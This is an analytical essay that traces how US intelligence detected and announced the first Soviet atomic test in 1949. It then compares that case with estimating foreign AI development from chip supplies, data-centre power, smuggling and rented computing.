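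Tracerlab very probably could not have dated the explosion to within an hour by chemistry. Even with molybdenum and barium, which give a more precise date than barium and zirconium, the chemists would have had to know both the measured ratio and the starting ratio to better than 1 per cent. Radioactive decay is random, so a measurement of 10,000 counts is uncertain by about 1 per cent, and a separated element giving ten counts a minute would take nearly 17 hours to produce that many. The chemists could have made this error small enough with stronger samples and longer counting, but they would still have been uncertain of the starting ratio, which depended on the bomb's fuel and on how the particles had formed.

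Northrup and Rock's statement that AFOAT-1 could not closely determine the time of the explosion without acoustic data is also evidence against the story. The company's best estimate was lucky, because the midpoint of the four-day range had about a 1 in 48 chance of being within an hour of the explosion if every moment in that range was equally likely.

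## From laboratory finding to presidential announcement and new estimates

By Wednesday 7 September 1949, Tracerlab had found fresh fission products, but few of the officials who would have to act on the finding could check the chemistry. The next morning William Webster, who handled atomic matters for Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, raised this problem with Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, Webster worried that the answer would depend on expert interpretation however many samples the Air Force collected, and that people who expected the Soviet bomb much later might refuse to believe the result. He suggested asking a few eminent scientists to judge the evidence.

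Wilson did not wait for them. He asked Spofford English, a radiochemist on his staff, to examine the Air Force's results, and by Friday noon English was satisfied with them. That evening Wilson telephoned Alex Longair of the British Embassy. Telling the British might technically have broken the Atomic Energy Act, but even a day's delay could have left them without samples.

Hillenkoetter's note to Truman, which lists four possible causes, is dated the same Friday. Hillenkoetter wrote that very few people had received the report because nobody had confirmed a man-made explosion. He also dated the American tests at Eniwetok to August 1948, about three months too late, which suggests he was not working closely with the staff of AFOAT-1. By the time he wrote the note, the Commission's chemist had accepted the evidence.

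### The Bush panel

Webster and Wilson chose Vannevar Bush as chairman because both the military and the Commission were likely to accept his judgement. He had also left the government. The other members were Oppenheimer, the physicist and former atomic energy commissioner Robert Bacher, and Admiral William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight.

Bush and Oppenheimer had both expected the Soviets to take much longer, and Oppenheimer had also doubted that aircraft could collect bomb debris at long range. Because the evidence contradicted their earlier opinions, their agreement was more convincing than that of AFOAT-1's staff, who had spent two years defending the detection programme.

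The panel met on Monday 19 September at AFOAT-1's headquarters in Washington, with General Vandenberg, about a dozen scientists and a British delegation under William Penney. Lloyd Zumwalt and Frederick Henriques presented Tracerlab's results, according to Invention & Technology, and the panel also heard from Los Alamos, the Navy and the British.

According to Hewlett and Duncan, the panel was confident because the composition and age of the fission products agreed across hundreds of samples, and because the debris had spread so widely that it must have come from a single large fission reaction. The panel could not yet determine the exact time and place of the explosion or be certain what the bomb was made of.

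Northrup and Rock report that the panel also considered other explanations and found none technically likely. The alternative that best fitted the chemistry would have required enough plutonium for a bomb. Even if that explanation had been correct, the Soviet Union would have had that much plutonium years before American forecasters expected.

Oppenheimer drafted the conclusion that the evidence was "consistent with the view" that an atomic bomb had produced the fission products. This wording is weak by itself, since evidence can be consistent with several explanations, but the panel also rejected the alternatives, which made the conclusion much stronger.

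Vandenberg was less guarded in his memorandum to Johnson of 22 September, which Burr quotes. He wrote that he believed an atomic bomb had exploded, based on "positive information" from the Air Force's detection system. He added that scientists from the Commission, Britain and the Office of Naval Research had confirmed the analysis.

### Doubts at the top and the fear of a leak

On 14 September Webster told Johnson that 95 per cent of the experts accepted that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent and would not yet consider announcing the evidence, even within the government. Sumner Pike, one of the atomic energy commissioners, was impatient. The Commission had a duty to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", and a leak seemed unavoidable because so many people already knew. But Webster and Wilson wanted firmer evidence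 first, and the commissioners reluctantly agreed to wait.

The panel's finding removed that reason for delay. The Commission sent a general by military plane to fetch its chairman, David Lilienthal, from his holiday on Martha's Vineyard, and on 20 September Lilienthal urged Truman to announce the explosion. Bacher had warned that about 300 people knew. Truman still wanted to wait because Britain had devalued the pound two days earlier, American unions were threatening strikes, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. Hewlett and Duncan add that Truman was not even certain the Russians had the bomb.

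Truman's aide George Elsey recorded the president's explanation in notes for the file on the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). Truman thought that the devaluation and the bomb together would be "2 shocks too much", and he wanted to be sure of the evidence. The notes are less reliable about dates. In a passage that Elsey crossed out, Truman hears on 28 August, the day before the test, of plutonium in the air off Kamchatka.

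Carlton Savage, a State Department official, recorded that his colleagues began preparing answers to likely questions on the evening of 19 September. Two days later Charles Ross, Truman's press secretary, told Savage that Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, and Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, were advising against an announcement. Ross thought Americans had had about all the bad news they could stand.

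Truman reviewed the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Wednesday. On Thursday he showed the panel's report to Senator Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman, and said he would announce the Soviet test the next day.

In Northrup and Rock's more dramatic account, someone at a meeting in Stephen Early's office on Friday 23 September recommended waiting a few days for more chemical analysis. Early then took a telephone call and told the meeting that a rumour of the test would be circulating within an hour, so the announcement had to go out immediately. The call may have ended a last argument about timing, but it cannot explain Truman's decision, because he had told McMahon the day before.

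Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives another motive, that the White House wanted to pre-empt Soviet triumphalism. This motive does not appear in Elsey's or Savage's notes. The fear of a leak has better support, since Pike and Bacher both raised it before Truman decided. Secrecy would have protected the detection system only until somebody talked, and the government would then have had to explain why it had hidden the news.

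In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) said that the government had evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He gave no date and did not say how the government knew. He also avoided the word "bomb" in describing the explosion, perhaps because he still had reservations. He assured Americans that the government had always taken into account that other nations would eventually develop the bomb. That was true, but the government had not expected the Soviet Union to do so in 1949.

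Webster was briefing the Joint Committee when the news came out, and some members talked vaguely of military reprisals. Then a clap of thunder shook the room and somebody exclaimed, "My God, that must be Number Two!" The press was calmer, and newspapers generally reported that the Soviets had succeeded about two years earlier than intelligence had predicted. The error in the most probable date was actually about twice that.

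### How ORE repeated mid-1953 on 20 September

On the day Lilienthal pleaded with Truman, ORE issued Intelligence Memorandum 225, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter, who oversaw ORE, had by then known about the radioactive air for at least eleven days.

Burr's explanation, that ORE had little to do with scientific intelligence by then, accounts for the date, which ORE took from the July estimate, but not for why nobody stopped the memorandum. Those who knew about the test were keeping the news to a small circle. Elsey, who worked in the White House, heard nothing until the public announcement. According to his notes, the only Cabinet members who knew beforehand were Acheson, Johnson and Treasury Secretary John Snyder. Officials drafting a report to Truman on bomb production could include only one cryptic reference to the test.

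Withdrawing the July estimate would also have been risky, because every office that had a copy would have wondered why. It therefore remained the agreed estimate, and on 20 September an analyst looking up the estimated date of the first Soviet bomb would still have found mid-1953. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee produced an extended estimate on 1 October, eight days after Truman's statement.

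### The Soviet reply

Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. When the Soviet news agency TASS replied to Truman, it did not admit to a test. It suggested that foreigners might have noticed blasting for power stations, mines, canals and roads. It also claimed that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the bomb since 1947, citing a speech by Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that November.

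Molotov had said that the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret". Time's *Atomic Age* remarked that American scientists had been saying much the same for two years. TASS now treated his remark as an announcement that the Soviets had the weapon, but its Russian and English texts differed. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported that the Russian text said the country "has this weapon in its possession", while the English text said it "had" the weapon, implying that it already had a bomb in 1947.

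The 1947 claim was false because the reactor that made the plutonium for the first bomb did not start until June 1948. Officials in Washington rejected the claim for a weaker reason, saying that American instruments would have detected any earlier explosion. But in November 1947 the Air Force had been responsible for detection for less than two months and had no regular sampling flights.

TASS had not denied the explosion, however. The CIA's *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion* found nearly unanimous agreement outside the Soviet bloc that the Soviets had the bomb, although Truman had published none of the evidence. Commentators guessed that the Americans had learned of the explosion from spies, seismographs or instruments that measured radioactivity in the air.

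Kim Philby, a Soviet agent at the British Embassy in Washington, disclosed AFOAT-1's capabilities to Moscow in 1949, according to Burr. Sharing the evidence with Britain had given the Americans extra samples and an independent check, but it had also exposed their method. The damage was limited because the Soviets could not hide open-air tests even when they knew how the Americans detected them.

### What the announcement set in motion

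Acheson said on 23 September that the Soviet test "makes no change in our policy". Within seven months the government had moved to expand bomb production, committed to work on a hydrogen bomb, and drafted NSC 68, a report calling for a large increase in military spending. The detection of the Soviet test played a different role in each.

The Soviet test was only a minor cause of the expansion of bomb production. McMahon had been pressing Johnson for more bombs since July, and officials from three departments had drafted the plans before the Bush panel met. The Commission wanted up to $30 million for waterworks at a Hanford reactor and $350 million for another uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The test gave supporters a new argument, but Truman declined to ask Congress for the money in the last days of its session, partly because the request would have made his reaction to the test seem stronger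 than it was.

The official forecasters had expected for years that a shortage of raw materials would limit the Soviet programme. That assumption did change quickly. William Borden, the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote that he saw no reason to expect such a limit.

The detection had a much clearer effect on the hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Scientists at Los Alamos had been studying such a weapon, known as the "Super", but it had little support from top officials. A week after the announcement, Lewis Strauss drafted a memorandum to his fellow commissioners, arguing that the United States had enjoyed absolute superiority until 23 September and now had only a shrinking lead. He thought a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb might restore that absolute superiority.

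Strauss told Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, about the hydrogen bomb on 5 October. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about it but wanted the question brought to him quickly. That same week the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez left Berkeley to promote the bomb in Washington, stopping on the way to see Edward Teller at Los Alamos. In its memorandum to Truman on the bomb, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission began by explaining that the Soviet explosion had led it to review its whole programme.

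The General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers under Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October and opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950, Truman nevertheless ordered work on it to continue.

Strauss counted the loss of superiority from the day of Truman's announcement, not from the test. He was responding to the news that the Soviets had the bomb, which he might not have learned for a long time without the filters. The Soviets intended to keep the test secret, and Lobner (2016), in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, dates their next explosion to 24 September 1951. If no spy or defector had revealed the first test, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb might have started as much as two years later.

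NSC 68 had several causes, including the communist victory in China and, according to Burr, the loss of the monopoly. Truman did not commit to the spending until after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The bomb may also have contributed to that war, since Burr writes that it emboldened Stalin to support the invasion. If Stalin hoped the bomb would make the United States more cautious, Truman's announcement helped him, because the bomb could not have deterred Americans who did not know about it.

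### How many bombs

The debris came from one bomb, and analysts could not determine from it how many more the Soviets had. The United States had dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki 24 days after testing its first, which suggested that a second Soviet bomb might follow quickly. But the Soviet programme had just enough plutonium for the bomb it tested.

The plutonium in the debris meant that a Soviet production reactor and an extraction plant must both have worked by the summer of 1949. In July, Arneson had still been unsure whether a suspected extraction plant was one. But analysts could not tell from the debris how many reactors were running, how large they were or how much uranium they had. To estimate a stockpile, they had to return to the kinds of evidence from which they had misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb.

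After underestimating Soviet capabilities, US intelligence now overestimated them. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets could use the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29, to bomb the northwestern United States and return. Targets farther east would require one-way flights until the Soviets could refuel bombers in the air. Burr comments that this estimate had little to do with the actual situation.

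NSC 68 included the CIA's estimates of the Soviet stockpile: 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 45 by mid-1951, and 200 by mid-1954. These figures implied an increase of 15 to 25 bombs in the first year, whereas the highest estimate the CIA gave Truman in July 1948 had implied about ten a year. The analysts had therefore raised the estimated production rate as well as moving the start of production to an earlier date.

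According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The CIA's range for mid-1951 was therefore probably several times too high. The comparison is not exact, because the CIA estimated what Soviet plants could produce, and a government may have plutonium that it has not yet made into usable bombs. Even so, the analysts had first underestimated the Soviets and then overestimated them, without good evidence of output in either case.

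A second Soviet test did not help the forecasters much. On 17 October 1951 Walter Bedell Smith, Hillenkoetter's successor, reported the interagency atomic committee's view in *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (Smith, 1951). He wrote that preliminary information on the new explosion gave no reason to revise the July estimate of the Soviet programme, and that fuller results were at least three or four weeks away. According to Burr, AFOAT-1's early analysis had also missed uranium-235 in the bomb. That omission was serious because uranium-235 would have meant that the Soviets had a source of bomb material besides their plutonium reactors.

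The debris gave no information about Soviet intentions. In October 1949 the intelligence agencies began an estimate of how the bomb would affect the chances of a Soviet attack. They disagreed so widely about Soviet aims that the CIA did not issue the estimate until April 1950.

### Krypton-85 as a measure of production

To estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making between tests, AFOAT-1 chose to measure krypton-85, a gas that escapes during plutonium extraction. The gas hardly reacts with anything, so rain does not remove it from the air the way it removes bomb debris. Its half-life of nearly eleven years gives it time to spread around the world. AFOAT-1 could therefore try to measure its buildup in the whole atmosphere, far from any plant.

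Reactors produce krypton-85 and plutonium in roughly fixed proportions, so an estimate of the krypton from Soviet plants could be converted into an estimate of Soviet plutonium. The analysts could measure the total in the air and subtract what other countries had released, after allowing for decay:

Soviet krypton = total krypton − American krypton − other countries' krypton

Extracting ten kilograms of plutonium, enough for one bomb, releases krypton-85 that undergoes about 170 trillion decays per second. Once the gas has mixed through the whole atmosphere, about one decay occurs every seven hours in each cubic metre of air, so analysts had to separate krypton from large volumes of air before they could measure it.

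Subtraction also magnifies errors. Suppose Soviet plants had released a fifth of the krypton in the air. If the analysts overestimated the total by 10 per cent but estimated everyone else's releases correctly, they would overestimate Soviet production by 50 per cent.

The United States knew its own krypton releases but needed figures from other countries. In March 1951 Northrup and a colleague discussed exchanging information with the British and Canadians, and the French programme later added another unknown. In July 1951 a Defense Department panel gave the krypton work high priority but noted that nobody knew enough about how the gas was distributed in the atmosphere. If more of it stayed near the plants or in the northern hemisphere than the analysts assumed, samples from a few places would give the wrong total.

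The Air Force spent years trying to improve its measurements of krypton-85. In 1960 it used U-2 aircraft to sample gases at high altitude, and by 1962 it had refrigerator-sized collectors it could place in American embassies, with or without the host government's approval. In 1965 it planned sampling flights from Argentina, presumably to learn how much of the gas had reached the southern hemisphere. Krypton-85 measurements could reveal plutonium production without a bomb test, but not how many bombs the Soviets had assembled or how much uranium-235 they had separated for other bombs.

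## Estimating foreign AI development from chips, power and data centres

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium. Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations in that run is the model's training compute. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat that the building must remove, so outsiders can estimate much of this computing power without the developers' help.

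Chip supply is also concentrated, as uranium supply seemed to be in 1945. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one firm makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. In the United States they can often check what they see against permits, since a company normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators.

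Where there are no permits, the cooling equipment is the best guide to a site's power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Staff count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its size and fans, and allow for heat from lighting and power supplies:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that computing equipment uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit.

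Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's estimates have been between 77 and 118 per cent of the values suggested by other evidence, but staff had adjusted the model using some of those values, so the test favours the model. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

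Repeated images also provide dates. Workers began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that the first building was running by June 2025, because it looked complete and coloured streaks in the image indicated that some of its fans were turning. In March 2026 water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that the building was still in use. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts of IT power and as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement.

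Trade records provide a separate count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs data can also reveal hidden trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

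By December 2026, Epoch AI's database of sites, most of them American, covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

### From a gigawatt to training compute

An analyst who knows a site's power can estimate how much training compute it could supply:

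C = (P ÷ p) × F × U × T

P is the power of the whole site, and p is the power needed for each chip, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so P/p is the number of chips. F is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, U is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and T is the length of the training run in seconds.

A GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, draws 1.4 kilowatts by itself. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the "all-in" figure at 2.12 kilowatts. Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and for cooling at a large operator's site give 2.92 kilowatts (1.4 × 1.74 × 1.2). At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, roughly midway between the two estimates, a one-gigawatt site could run 400,000 GB300s.

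SemiAnalysis gives the GB300 chip's top speed as 5,000 trillion operations per second with the 8-bit numbers common in training the largest models. An analyst could easily double this by mistake, because NVIDIA advertises 720,000 trillion for a rack of 72 chips, or 10,000 trillion each. Epoch AI explains that NVIDIA's figures normally assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the multiplications, and that most training of leading models does not use it.

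No satellite image shows U or T. Figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model imply that its chips achieved about 17 per cent of their top 8-bit speed. Assuming a somewhat better 25 per cent, and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

C = 400,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.25 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations

In the table, the range for power uses Epoch AI's margin of error, and the range for power per chip comes from the two estimates above. The ranges for the other three factors are rough assumptions.

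| Factor | Value used | Range | Possible error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power (P) | 1 gigawatt | 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts | 1.4 times |
| Power per chip (p) | 2.5 kilowatts | 2.12 to 2.92 kilowatts | 1.2 times |
| Speed of the chips (F) | 5 × 10¹⁵ per second | Half to double | 2 times |
| Share of speed achieved (U) | 25 per cent | 17 to 38 per cent | 1.5 times |
| Length of run (T) | 100 days | 50 to 200 days | 2 times |

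The wide range for speed allows for a wrong guess about the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger's Huawei chips supply a little under half as much computing per megawatt as GB300s would. By contrast, SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, a close relative of the GB300, although each Rubin chip also draws more power. The right guess also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months and the record power every ten, so computing per megawatt at the largest sites has grown by roughly 40 per cent a year.

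If the five errors are independent, some will partly cancel others. Combining them in the usual way, by adding the squares of their logarithms, gives an overall error of a factor of about three in either direction, a range of 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. If all five errors went the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten.

Better satellite images would hardly improve the estimate. Even if an analyst knew the site's power exactly, the overall error would fall only from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 2.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from which chips are inside and how long the owner runs them on one model. An analyst needs purchase records or somebody who works there to find out.

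### Computing that the counts miss

The calculation also assumes that analysts know about the site and that a developer uses all of it for training. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, shows how much a count of known sites can miss. It adds up the chips, in H100-equivalents, that Chinese companies could have obtained or used by each route.

| Source of China's computing | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
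|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Just over half of the total comes from smuggled and rented chips, which are the hardest to count. Nick Corvino, a colleague at ChinaTalk, separately estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their models and also got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The agreement also doesn't show how the total divides between rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which an analyst would need to know to predict the effect of a new export rule.

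**Smuggled chips.** Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted towards China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). To estimate the total, analysts have to guess what share of the smuggling has been detected, and Epoch AI considers 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Those rates alone would imply a total between 375,000 and 3 million. Epoch AI narrowed the range by also estimating sales on the Chinese black market, and arrived at 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single new case can change such estimates. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of hardware.

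Huawei stockpiled foreign-made chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits, before it lost access to them. SemiAnalysis credits this stockpile with sustaining Huawei's production of AI chips through 2024 and 2025. A forecast based only on Chinese factories' capacity would have underestimated Huawei's output, just as a survey of Soviet mines would have missed the uranium captured in Germany. Epoch AI now regards high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint. The memory supply may be a better basis for a forecast than the number of factories, provided Huawei has not stockpiled or smuggled much memory too.

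**Sites that serve users.** After training a model, a company needs chips to run it for customers, and from the air those chips look the same as chips used for training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to use them to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. An analyst who applied the formula to that site would count a large amount of training compute that DeepSeek does not expect to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements of power draw might distinguish training from other work, though a foreign government would need very detailed readings from the site. Analysts often do not know who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at a 221-megawatt Chinese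 site.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts. Under the assumptions used for the one-gigawatt site, a 10-megawatt site could run 4,000 GB300s and perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A developer could also spread one training run over several such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, work that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 10 megawatts in about five years.

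### The rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the US government tried to close the largest of these gaps. Until then, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries even when they could not legally import them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the change, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies with headquarters in other countries under a US arms embargo.

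The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. Officials will therefore have to enforce the rule through contracts and customer checks. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting an order between sites.

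The rule may also improve the estimates. Data centres already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the US government should learn about some of the rented chips that Zakaria could only guess at. It will learn less about providers who are more willing to break the rule.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the company, that the Beijing developer Moonshot AI expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all the computing it rents overseas. The company made this prediction a week after the rule took effect, and it has a reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes for looser rules. If the prediction is right, losing that computing would delay a release by at least six months, which means that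 computing does affect when a capability arrives.

Moonshot's past performance would have been hard to predict from the chips it was known to have. In July 2026 its Kimi K3 model came close to the leading American systems despite the company's comparatively limited computing resources (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained this by accusing Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned GB300s, using more of them in Thailand, and distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the answers of a more capable one (ChinaTechNews 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan 2026) described a contract for 32 servers with banned chips, which Moonshot disputes.

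A model could outperform a forecast because of better methods, hidden chips or distillation, and each explanation has different implications for the next forecast. Hidden chips would mean that the analyst's chip count was too low, while better methods would mean that the count was right but the analyst had overestimated how much computing the model required.

Distillation also makes the chip rule's effect harder to measure. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. If it does, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the delay was due to a shortage of chips.

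### What DeepSeek's models showed

The best-known surprise of this kind came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 did about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it said it had trained on just 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of 2022.

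DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took 2.79 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. At top 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, so the run achieved about 17 per cent of that maximum.

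Many commentators concluded that chip counts were a poor guide to what China could do, and the figures for V3 support them. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers had legally bought about 116,000 H800s, and V3 used less than 2 per cent of that number. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would have drawn about 2.7 megawatts, so a satellite search could easily have missed it. Nobody could have used the national total to rule out such a model in 2025, or even a year earlier.

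Defenders of export controls thought the case showed a weakness in the 2022 rules more than the futility of controls, since the H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run and, as DeepSeek noted, left out earlier research and experiments. The company also had chips that it did not use for V3. Since DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could adopt them and apply them to far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

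Both views are largely right, but they concern different forecasts. A chip shortage can keep a company from running as many experiments or serving as many users as its rivals, and so from staying ahead, but it did not stop DeepSeek from matching a particular capability within months. The critics' point matters more for predicting when a Chinese company would first produce a model as good as o1.

The most likely mistake in such a forecast would have been to assume that a follower needs as much computing as the leader did. A similar assumption about pace had worked fairly well for the Soviet bomb, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. Z.AI, for example, says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. This is the company's own claim, and fewer parameters do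 not always mean less training, but if it is even roughly true, a forecast based on the older design would be very inaccurate.

A site with 10 megawatts of GB300s, a newer chip, would need about eight days to perform as many operations as V3's main training run.

### Does computing limit the date or the scale?

The supply of uranium limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could build more than it delayed the first one. Computing differs from uranium in several ways that matter for estimating foreign AI development.

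A training run for a leading model can occupy one of the world's largest sites for months, so a shortage of computing can delay even the first model of its kind. The one-gigawatt site would need 100 days for the run calculated above. Horinger would need about 3.4 years, even if Huawei devoted every chip there to the run. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity and could finish in under three months. At this scale, chips limit the date of a model much more than ore limited the date of the Soviet bomb.

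Physics limited how far designers could reduce a reactor's first load of uranium, but there is no known minimum for the computing needed to reach a given AI capability. If better methods halved that computing every year, a developer who waited a year before starting at Horinger would need 1.7 years to train an equally capable model and would finish about eight months sooner than one who had started immediately. An estimate of the earliest possible date that assumes today's methods could therefore be too late, even if the chip count were exact.

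Unlike the uranium in a bomb, a chip can also be reused to train one model after another and then to serve users. Counting chips therefore lets an analyst estimate how fast their owner can do computing work. To estimate when a model will be ready, the analyst also has to know how the owner divides the chips between training and other uses.

Copying can save more work than it could in the 1940s. Even with Fuchs's help, Soviet scientists had to make their own plutonium, but someone who steals a finished AI model doesn't need to train it. Distilling an existing model can also replace part of the training for a new one.

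Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and the number of people or tasks it can serve depends directly on how many chips they have. Analysts can therefore estimate that capacity from chip counts, much as they estimated the size of the Soviet stockpile from estimates of its uranium ore supply. Chip counts are probably more reliable, because analysts have sales records for many of the chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of two, Chinese companies could not offer their models on anything like the scale of the whole American industry.

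The gap could narrow quickly if American policy changed. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In January 2026 the US government set out terms for licensing some chip exports to China, capping the volume of each product at half of what is sold to American users (Federal Register, 2026). Ten months later it restricted renting chips abroad. An analyst in Washington who forecasts China's computing power therefore also has to forecast US government decisions.

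## Whether a new AI capability leaves anything like bomb debris

Chip counts are evidence of what a developer could train. In September 1949 the Air Force had evidence that the Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb, even though the official forecast was wrong by years. The equivalent for AI would be a trace that comes from the new capability itself and reaches outsiders whether or not they expected it.

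### What made the debris good evidence

The Soviet government kept its test under tight security, as Invention & Technology notes, but it could not stop the debris from crossing its border. Analysis of the debris showed that it could not be natural, dated the explosion to within a few days, and revealed what the bomb was made of, though not how its parts fitted together.

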